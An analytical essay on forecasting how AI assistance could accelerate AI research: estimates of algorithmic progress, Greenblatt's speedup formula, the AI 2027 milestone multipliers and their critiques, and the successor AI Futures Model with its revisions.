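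This makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, describes a hypothetical world in which everybody switches to the Transformer in 2018 and then only builds bigger models. The usual method would still show algorithmic progress every year, even with no new discoveries, because the Transformer saves more compute as models grow.

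If much of the measured progress is of this kind, faster researchers will speed it up less than Greenblatt's formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, so better algorithms always help. Suppose that it depends instead on

min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a related approach and model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. On that assumption, a runaway acceleration from software alone is impossible.

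It is uncertain how much of the real progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain since the LSTM to two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. But their experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also didn't test improvements in training data or in the later stages of training. Companies may also have found algorithms that need scale because they were scaling up. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that suit it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

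*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the distortion is probably small in the figures that companies calculate for themselves. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. For a fairer comparison, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the true efficiency gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

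In this example, extra training compute accounts for about a quarter of the apparent gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same were true of Greenblatt's two thirds, only about half of all progress would speed up when researchers do, and an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.39 times as fast instead of 1.51. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. His argument is plausible for company figures but weaker for public estimates, which often cover many years.

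### The share of progress due to algorithms

The two-thirds share has to come from somewhere. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year and training compute grows t-fold, the share of growth in effective compute due to algorithms is

ln a / (ln a + ln t)

If t is 4.5, roughly the historical rate, a share of two thirds would require algorithms to become about 20 times as efficient every year.

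Most estimates are lower, although newer ones tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It separates the effect of training compute from everything else, and its main estimate is that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less training compute each year. That makes the algorithmic share 54%. The estimate ranges from 2 to 50 times for different families of models, and two other methods in the paper gave central figures of 10 and 20 times. Only the figure of 20 would support Greenblatt's split if training compute had kept growing at its old rate.

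MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher range, 16 to 60 times per year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly compute requirements fall for matching an *existing* level of capability. A company can reduce them partly through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The small model needs little compute because the large one has already been trained, but distillation does not by itself produce a better model than any before. Rapid catch-up is therefore weak evidence of how much progress at the frontier comes from algorithms.

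The estimates may also be too high. At 10 times per year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that the two models don't look different enough for that, though he still guesses about 10 times per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He thinks better data explains much of the gap.

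Training nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively attributes this 600-fold reduction to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). These are guesses by somebody who disclaims expertise, but on these numbers data accounts for nearly half of the improvement that isn't due to cheaper hardware.

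That matters for the conversion, because Greenblatt's formula has only two inputs, labour and compute. AI can help researchers filter data or build practice tasks for training. But companies also pay human experts to write training material, and faster coding does not make those experts write faster. Gains from using hardware better are limited by the maximum amount of work the chips can do. If a company's training code already gets half of the possible work out of its chips, AI can at most double that, however quickly it finds the improvements.

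Algorithms nevertheless seem to account for a large share of progress at the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, so the low numbers do not leave out a large amount of reinforcement learning.

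Outsiders estimate algorithmic progress as whatever compute doesn't explain, so they will have underestimated that progress if they credited recent models with too much compute. If training compute had only doubled each year, for example, Ho and colleagues' sixfold improvement would put the algorithmic share at 72%. However, Kaplan was writing only about most of the year's models, and the largest may have used more compute. He also gave no number for the algorithmic share.

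With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, the share changes the results as follows.

| Share of progress due to algorithms | Overall speedup, uplift of 1.78 | Overall speedup, uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.39 | 7.4 |
| 67% | 1.25 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 1.30 | 1.62 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.34 | 1.69 | 3.9 |

If Kaplan is right, AI assistance to researchers speeds up overall progress more than Greenblatt's constants imply, because less of the progress comes from the part that AI assistance doesn't affect. But even if all progress came from algorithms, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make progress only 1.77 times as fast, since they would still share the same experiment compute. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his view,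 because a company can train its final models with fairly little compute and still need many chips for the experiments that show it how to do so.

The uncertainties in the exponent and the share compound. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which its staff survey had put at 4, so an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical that a doubling would take that much. In his formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Yet with a labour exponent of 0.3, the low end of his range, and an algorithmic share of one half, the uplift needed for a doubling is 39. With an exponent of 0.7 and a share of 90%, it is 2.9.

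## How AI 2027 modelled the multiplier

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI systems take over its research during 2027 and are superintelligent by the end of that year. Two research supplements give the numbers behind the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it will take to get from that point to superintelligence. Both forecasts rely on the algorithmic progress multiplier, which they call the "AI R&D progress multiplier".

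### The baseline and the milestones

The multiplier compares how fast the same company would progress at the same moment with and without AI help, excluding growth in training compute. A multiplier of 5 in 2027 therefore means five times the pace that people alone would manage in 2027, when many of the easier ideas have already been found, rather than five times the pace of 2024.

The humans-only company can still use AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a static role. It can run experiments on AI models and generate training data with them, but it can't use them to write code or suggest ideas. Its staff and chips follow OpenBrain's past growth. Without that rule, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing the researchers its AI had replaced, because the humans-only company would lose them too and be very slow.

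Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. They estimate a multiplier for each milestone and how long people would need to reach the next one without AI help.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier | Humans-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (but a 15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
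| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

In AI 2027, the multiplier is already 1.5 in early 2026, Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). It keeps rising after 2027 and reaches a million by 2035, although Kokotajlo and Lifland put little effort into the 2035 figure.

AI 2027 defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI that does every coding task in AI research at least as well as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

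The *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the company's median researcher. If the best human were worth three median ones, the AI would be worth nine of the best. It is also 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. In the story this is roughly Agent-5, which runs as 400,000 copies in November 2027. *Artificial superintelligence* has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

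### Why a superhuman coder is worth only a factor of five

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Since the rest of the research cycle would take about as long as before, the gain would come mainly from getting more out of a fixed stock of chips. They estimate five effects.

| Effect | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
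| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and hopeless runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots, since the agents are all copies | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest effect depends on how companies divide their compute among teams. Suppose a team normally gets 20% of the compute. If the company gave it all of the compute, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If code took almost no time to write, the team could run experiments back to back and go about five times as fast. The company could then speed up its most valuable project whenever it wanted.

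Multiplying the five effects gives a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it a guess.

Multiplying separate estimates in this way probably gives too high a number. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 rejected as too high. AI 2027 also cites a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated both the separate effects of a much larger and faster AI workforce and its overall effect. The separate effects multiplied to about 14, but the direct estimates of the overall effect averaged about 5. A superhuman coder might also help in ways that the list omits, such as building better training environments, so the true figure could still be 5 or higher.

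The formulas from the previous sections can also be used to check the forecast's multiplier of 5. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now code 100 times as fast, their uplift is about 2 under Amdahl's law and 10 under Cobb-Douglas. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, these become multipliers of 1.5 and 3.5. Getting 5 from an uplift of 10 takes an exponent of 0.7, the top of his range. The forecast thus assumes that researchers can use abundant code to replace a good deal of thought and compute. This is generous, though it may be right for coders this fast and numerous.

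### The later multipliers

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mainly on surveys. They first imagined that everyone at OpenBrain worked 30 times as fast on the same chips. Researchers would then have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour's worth of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since work at the leading companies needs more compute.

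Their formula implies that a thirtieth of the compute would reduce progress to 26% of its usual pace, so researchers working 30 times as fast would make progress nearly 8 times as fast. They wrote 22% and 7, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. This nearly eightfold speedup matches a labour exponent of 0.6 in Greenblatt's formula, close to the value he chose. The poll's unadjusted answer would have given a factor of 14.

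They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. Finally, they roughly halved the product because the AI researchers would mostly be copies of one another, which gave 26. A second estimate, based on the five employees' direct answers, came to 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised at how closely the two agreed. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, however, which makes the agreement less impressive.

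That factor comes from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best people would make progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff were all as good as its median. They attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of roughly 8 gives 2,000 for superintelligence. The estimate of how much better than any human an AI could be at choosing experiments therefore rests on eight people's impressions of their colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of diminishing returns near the top of the human range, but that is weak evidence about what happens far above it.

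### From multipliers to dates

The humans-only times involve at least as much guesswork. For their estimate of four years between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered three cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be good enough at research. They gave a 25% chance that it would lack skills the company could teach it without much more compute, which would take people about two years, and a 60% chance that the missing skills would require much more compute or a scientific advance, which would take about five years.

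AI 2027 calculated the next gap by assuming diminishing returns. If it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 level of effort, to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and five more years to build a superhuman one, total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The next improvement is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so total effort has to grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years in the table. If the first improvement took ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

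Dividing the humans-only time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human research takes 9.6 months. But AI improves along the way, so the simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. If H is the humans-only time and the multiplier grows from a to b as the work gets done, the calendar time is

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

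For H = 4 years, a = 5 and b = 25, the first gap takes about 4.8 months, and the next two take 3.6 and 1.9 months. The company therefore completes 118 years of human research in about ten months. This is how the story can go from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

### A bet against Amdahl's law?

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, doubted that any research process could speed up this much. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman (2025) points out that AI development involves far more than designing and running experiments. People also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and judge how well a model writes, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. AI would have to accelerate practically all of them to reach a 2,000-fold speedup.

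Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated an objection of this kind. They argued that even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments, because each one would teach the researchers more. Newman accepted that this works when progress is the product of the number of experiments and their quality, but he didn't think it worked for a long list of different activities. For example, a better choice of experiments may not help much if nobody can tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions are any good.

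He gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but barely helps with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at everything else.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the definitions of the milestones rule this case out. A superhuman AI researcher has to outdo people at whatever activity would otherwise hold research back, so an AI that fell short at 10 important activities would not qualify. According to another reply, such an AI also works 30 times as fast. Even if it were no better than a person at the last 10 activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. A lower limit would have to come from something other than labour, such as compute.

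Newman answered that speed and numbers don't always make up for poor quality. If AI systems are bad at choosing experiments, a huge number of fast ones will still choose badly, and people will have to choose instead. That is true, but an AI with this weakness is not yet a superhuman AI researcher. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman said he should withdraw the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean somebody with that job title, whereas Greenblatt expected the AI would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. With definitions this broad, Newman thought the milestones themselves might take longer to reach.

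So the definitions protect the multipliers from Newman's objection, but only by making the dates harder to meet. They protect the superhuman coder's multiplier less than the others, because that milestone covers only engineering, and planning and interpreting results can still slow research. In a later Second Thoughts essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that automating 80% of an engineer's work would speed up AI research by much less than five times, because progress also depends on compute and data. To reach five times, AI would have to automate much more than that or bring other advantages, such as better research taste.

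Kokotajlo and Lifland would probably agree that saving time is not enough, since most of the effects they list are ways to get more from the same compute. So the disagreement about the factor of 5 is mostly about how much compute a company can save with unlimited code, which neither side has measured.

In one example from Newman's essay, AI could reach a multiplier of 2,500, his figure for the end of the story, by choosing experiments that are 10 times as informative, learning 5 times as much from each one, avoiding the bugs that ruin half of all runs, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Newman thinks any one of these would be remarkable, but he concedes elsewhere that his disbelief could be a failure of intuition.

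### The years before the superhuman coder

The multipliers in the table apply only after AI can do all the coding, so the *Timelines Forecast* also needs values for the earlier years, when AI does part of it. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The model therefore starts in 2025 with a multiplier of about 1.1. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median estimate was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5, both higher than the 5 in the *Takeoff Forecast*.

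Lifland meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially as AI closed the gap to the superhuman coder. With his median, that part grows from 0.1 to 7.5, a factor of 75. If x is the share of the gap that AI has crossed, the multiplier is

1 + 0.1 × 75^x

Halfway there, the multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87. Its excess over 1 has grown almost ninefold, but progress is still less than twice as fast as without AI.

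Training compute also keeps growing in this forecast, and it accounts for half of AI progress at the 2024 rate. The overall speedup in AI progress is therefore the average of the multiplier and 1, or 1.43 at the halfway point.

However, the published code mistakenly made the whole multiplier grow exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5, instead of only the part above 1. The two versions start and finish at the same values but differ a great deal in between.

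| Share of the gap crossed | Multiplier as intended | Overall speedup | Multiplier as coded | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.83 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 1.43 | 3.06 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 2.27 | 5.10 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 4.75 | 8.50 | 4.75 |

Suppose the whole gap is 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median. AI crosses it in about 39 months with the intended multipliers and about 31 months with the multipliers in the code.

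A blogger called titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. Because the multiplier grows exponentially, tracing it back in time takes it below 1, and with a 60-month gap this happens only about three months before the starting date. The code therefore implied that AI assistance had been slowing research down until shortly before the forecast began, and had slowed it more at earlier dates. This contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate for 2022 to 2024. The intended formula avoids the problem because it approaches 1 in the past and never goes below it.

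The AI Futures Project accepted this criticism and paid titotal $500. Correcting the interpolation moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months, according to the group's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The model also had a more basic error, which Lifland described to Filan. It assumed that a multiplier of 2 would make software improve twice as fast as in 2024, which ignores diminishing returns. Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI with a multiplier of a million, which would still make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as good as they could be. The *Takeoff Forecast* avoids this error because its humans-only times already allow for diminishing returns.

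A May 2025 update to Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement improved its treatment of diminishing returns, which added 13 months to the median forecast for a superhuman coder in the simpler of its two models and 8 months in the other. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with a new model that treats coding and research taste separately.

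### How much the numbers depend on judgement

titotal also argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project's response was that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". A prospective law student, for example, has to make some assumption about when AI might do a lawyer's job.

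The case for modelling seems right, partly because the group's published assumptions and code let others find this model's mistakes. They could not have found the nine-month error in an unexplained guess. Readers can also vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. If the superhuman coder's multiplier were 2.5 instead of 5, with the others unchanged, the step to a superhuman AI researcher would take 7.5 months instead of 4.8. Halving all four multipliers, or doubling all the humans-only times, would double the time to superintelligence from about ten months to twenty.

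But the calculation doesn't test its assumptions, and different guesses can give a much slower result from the same equations. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% range for how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one is 2.3 to 380 years. With the AI speedup, the range is about two weeks to 56 years. In their median case, superintelligence arrives in 2028, but their range extends beyond 2100.

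The story's dates also did not come from the simulation. Lifland told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly explained the group's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast influenced how far apart the milestones were. Changing the story's timing would have required a lot of rewriting. The story's agreement with the model is therefore not independent support for either.

The inputs will be hard to check even after the fact. Lifland considers the humans-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. Nobody will observe those times either, since companies would have to stop using AI for years. The pace of progress in 2026 gives some evidence about the early multipliers, but little about a multiplier of 250. Even a correct forecast date would leave the multipliers in doubt, because errors in the inputs can offset each other. One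 participant in the discussion of Newman's post thought the multipliers were too high and the humans-only times somewhat too long, and those errors would partly cancel out.

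## The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* assigned a multiplier to each milestone by judgement. Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), calculates the multiplier from three inputs to research: coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. These inputs produce better algorithms, which make better AI, which then adds to coding labour and research taste. An interactive website lets readers change the assumptions and see how the forecast dates change.

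### From coding tasks to better algorithms

The model treats coding as many separate tasks. The share of these tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. By default, the curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, so that AI can fully automate coding instead of only approaching full automation.

The labour going into any one task is

human labour + η × compute for running AI coders

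where η is the amount of labour that AI supplies per unit of compute. It is zero until AI can do the task. After that it grows as a power of effective compute, so AI keeps getting more efficient at tasks it has already taken over. People move to the tasks where they still add most.

The model combines the tasks using the CES formula with ρ = −2, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/3, so plenty of labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. If AI can do a share f of the tasks and its labour on them is practically unlimited, total coding labour is (1 − f)^−1.5 times what the company's people would supply alone. Automating half the tasks is then equivalent to having 2.8 times as many coders, and automating 90% is equivalent to having 32 times as many. With no substitution between tasks, the figures would be 2 and 10.

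The model next takes the square root of coding labour, because extra coders help less than faster ones. Having four times as many coders helps as much as having the same coders work twice as fast.

Let L be the resulting coding speed, and let K be experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, since doubling the chips less than doubles their value. Both are multiples of their starting levels. The company's output of experiments is

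X = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

This is an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, so there is a limit to how much progress can come from increasing one input alone. Lifland avoided exact Cobb-Douglas because it would allow unlimited progress from unlimited compute, even with the same staff, which he finds implausible.

Research taste, T, then multiplies the output of experiments. If taste doubles, the company gets twice as much out of the same experiments. With S for algorithmic efficiency, the last step is

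growth rate of S ∝ T × X / S^β

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the economists' version of this formula. At Lifland's median value of about 0.315, accumulated research has to roughly double for algorithms to become ten times as efficient. Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute. This determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is, which in turn affect the pace of further research.

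The company also needs compute for training runs and for running the AI coders. The model divides compute in fixed proportions, although a real company would presumably shift it to wherever it helped most. Brendan Halstead, who worked on the model, said the best division was hard to define. A company that only wanted the best AI at the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments at first and then switch entirely to training, which no company does.

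### Ten times as much coding labour

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour, with compute and taste held fixed, would make research in the model roughly 15 times as fast. In the formula, that limit is α^(1/ρ), so α is about 0.66.

Now suppose a company gets ten times as much coding labour, while its experiment compute and taste stay the same. Its coding speed L rises to the square root of 10, or 3.16, and

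X = [0.66 + 0.34 × 3.16^−0.155]^(−1/0.155) = 1.45

Algorithmic progress is 1.45 times as fast. Ten times as much experiment compute, with the same coding labour, would make it about 2.6 times as fast.

This value of α is also consistent with two other estimates. The model's median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI assistance was worth having 1.8 times as many coders, which gives a multiplier of 1.10, matching Lifland's own figure of 1.1 for that time. It also implies that a company with a tenth of its usual experiment compute would work at 36% of its usual pace, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for *AI 2027*.

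The table compares the model with Greenblatt's formula, in which the multiplier is uplift raised to the power of 0.55. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because Greenblatt's uplift applies to all of a researcher's work, while the model's L applies only to coding.

| Coding labour | Equivalent speed | Multiplier in the model | Greenblatt's multiplier, if all work sped up this much |
|---|---|---|---|
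| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.45 | 1.88 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.01 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 2.69 | 6.68 |
| Unlimited | – | 15 | No limit |

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants. His formula requires an uplift of about 5.3 to double overall progress, and he believes the AI Futures Model would require about 8. If only coding sped up, the speedup would have to be larger. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, and coders would have to work about 23 times as fast to achieve that. If they worked 8 times as fast, algorithmic progress would be only 1.9 times as fast. But researchers who did everything 8 times as fast would also have more time to think about each experiment. If that made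 their experiments about a third more valuable, an uplift of 8 would be enough.

The ceiling of 15 is very uncertain. The modellers' 90% range for it runs from 2 to about 200. Ten times the coding labour would speed up algorithmic progress by 11% if the ceiling were 2, and by 86% if it were 200.

### When AI can do all the coding

The same equations apply throughout, but the modellers divide the simulation into three stages because different parts of the equations dominate at different times.

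The coding automation stage ends with the *Automated Coder*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is weaker than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast.

In the summer 2026 version of the model, AI makes coding about 32 times as fast by the time the Automated Coder arrives. With α at 0.66, this gives a multiplier of about 2.7 from coding alone, or 1.7 if the 32 stands for extra coders instead of faster ones. For something like the superhuman coder, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies, the formula gives about 3.8, while AI 2027 used 5. These two figures are fairly close considering how they were derived, but in the new model a company that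 has automated all its coding is evidently still far from an explosion.

From here on, taste matters more. Doubling the multiplier through coding takes about 95 times as much coding labour, and the next doubling takes far more than that, whereas doubling taste doubles the multiplier every time. Lifland therefore expects any very fast acceleration to come mostly from taste.

The second stage lasts until AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and can replace all human researchers. For most of this stage, AI taste adds little. The model averages the taste of everyone choosing experiments, and AI replaces the people it is better than. An AI with the median researcher's taste would bring the lower half of the staff up to the median, making research about 12% more productive. An AI as good as the best researcher would bring everyone up to that level, making research about 3.4 times as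 productive. Together with coding at 32 times the speed, the multiplier would be about 9.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The modellers ask whether progress could keep accelerating through better taste alone, without more compute or further help from coding. At Lifland's original median values, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency produces an AI with about 1.8 times the taste. But the next tenfold gain takes about 2.1 times as much accumulated research as the last one. Taste therefore improves slightly too slowly to offset the extra research needed, and each doubling of the multiplier takes 20% longer than the one before.

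In AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up by at least as much as in AI 2027. Growing compute can also take AI to superintelligence when improvements in research taste alone wouldn't. Before adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland got a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three.

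### Putting a number on taste

The AI Futures Model assumes that taste varies among researchers along a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with the median set at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

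The figure of 3.7 comes mostly from surveys that asked people to compare top and median researchers at AI companies. A survey with 12 responses also supports the shape of the curve, because it found that the step up in taste for each standard deviation was about as large near the top of the field as it was from the middle upwards. The modellers advise great caution about these results.

The model also needs an estimate of how quickly AI moves along this scale. There was no long record of AI research taste to extrapolate, so the modellers looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range at other skills. They assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI taste by the same number of standard deviations. Around the human range, each standard deviation multiplies taste by roughly the same factor, which is a reasonable guess. The model also sets an upper limit on taste,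 so the gains get smaller far beyond the best human, but it's hard to say what evidence would show where that limit lies.

In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project revised these parameters after seeing a research taste evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. Lifland raised the slope of AI taste from 2.1 to 2.3 and the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. With every other parameter held at Lifland's December values, these changes affect the feedback loop from taste alone as follows.

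| Estimates | Slope of AI taste | Top researcher compared with median | Each doubling of the multiplier takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the revision | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, after it | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% less time |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 11% less time |

The three forecasters give nearly the same estimates of the top researcher's advantage, but they differ on whether progress slows down or runs away. They disagree mostly about the slope, which has the least evidence behind it.

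### Forecasts and revisions

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The simpler of the two AI 2027 timelines models, run the same way, had predicted one in January 2027. About two years of the five-year difference come from giving early AI assistance less effect, partly by fixing the old model's errors in handling diminishing returns and interpolation. Slower expected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and counting experiment compute as an input, which the old timelines model didn't do, adds about another. Changes to other estimates, mostly of how quickly AI was improving at coding, account for the remaining year.

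The forecasters combine the model's output with their own judgment. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032. His main reasons were that the model might contain unknown mistakes and that it assumes data will improve in step with algorithms, when data could easily be scarcer. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was around the end of 2029. He wrote that his intuition favoured earlier dates but was probably wrong.

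By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Much of the change came from expecting faster growth in METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In December both had expected the time horizon to double every 5.5 months. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

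The summer revision added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on the coding speedup. A simple version of the second assumes that the coding speedup minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, and calculates when the speedup will reach the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. The speedup minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about spring 2028.

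All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the full versions share one projection of how effective compute will grow. Lifland had also seen the simple version's results before choosing his parameters for the speedup method. The agreement is some evidence that the forecast didn't depend on the time horizon alone, but it is much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

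Halstead published his own forecast for the first time in this revision. His model results put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The group said its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it.

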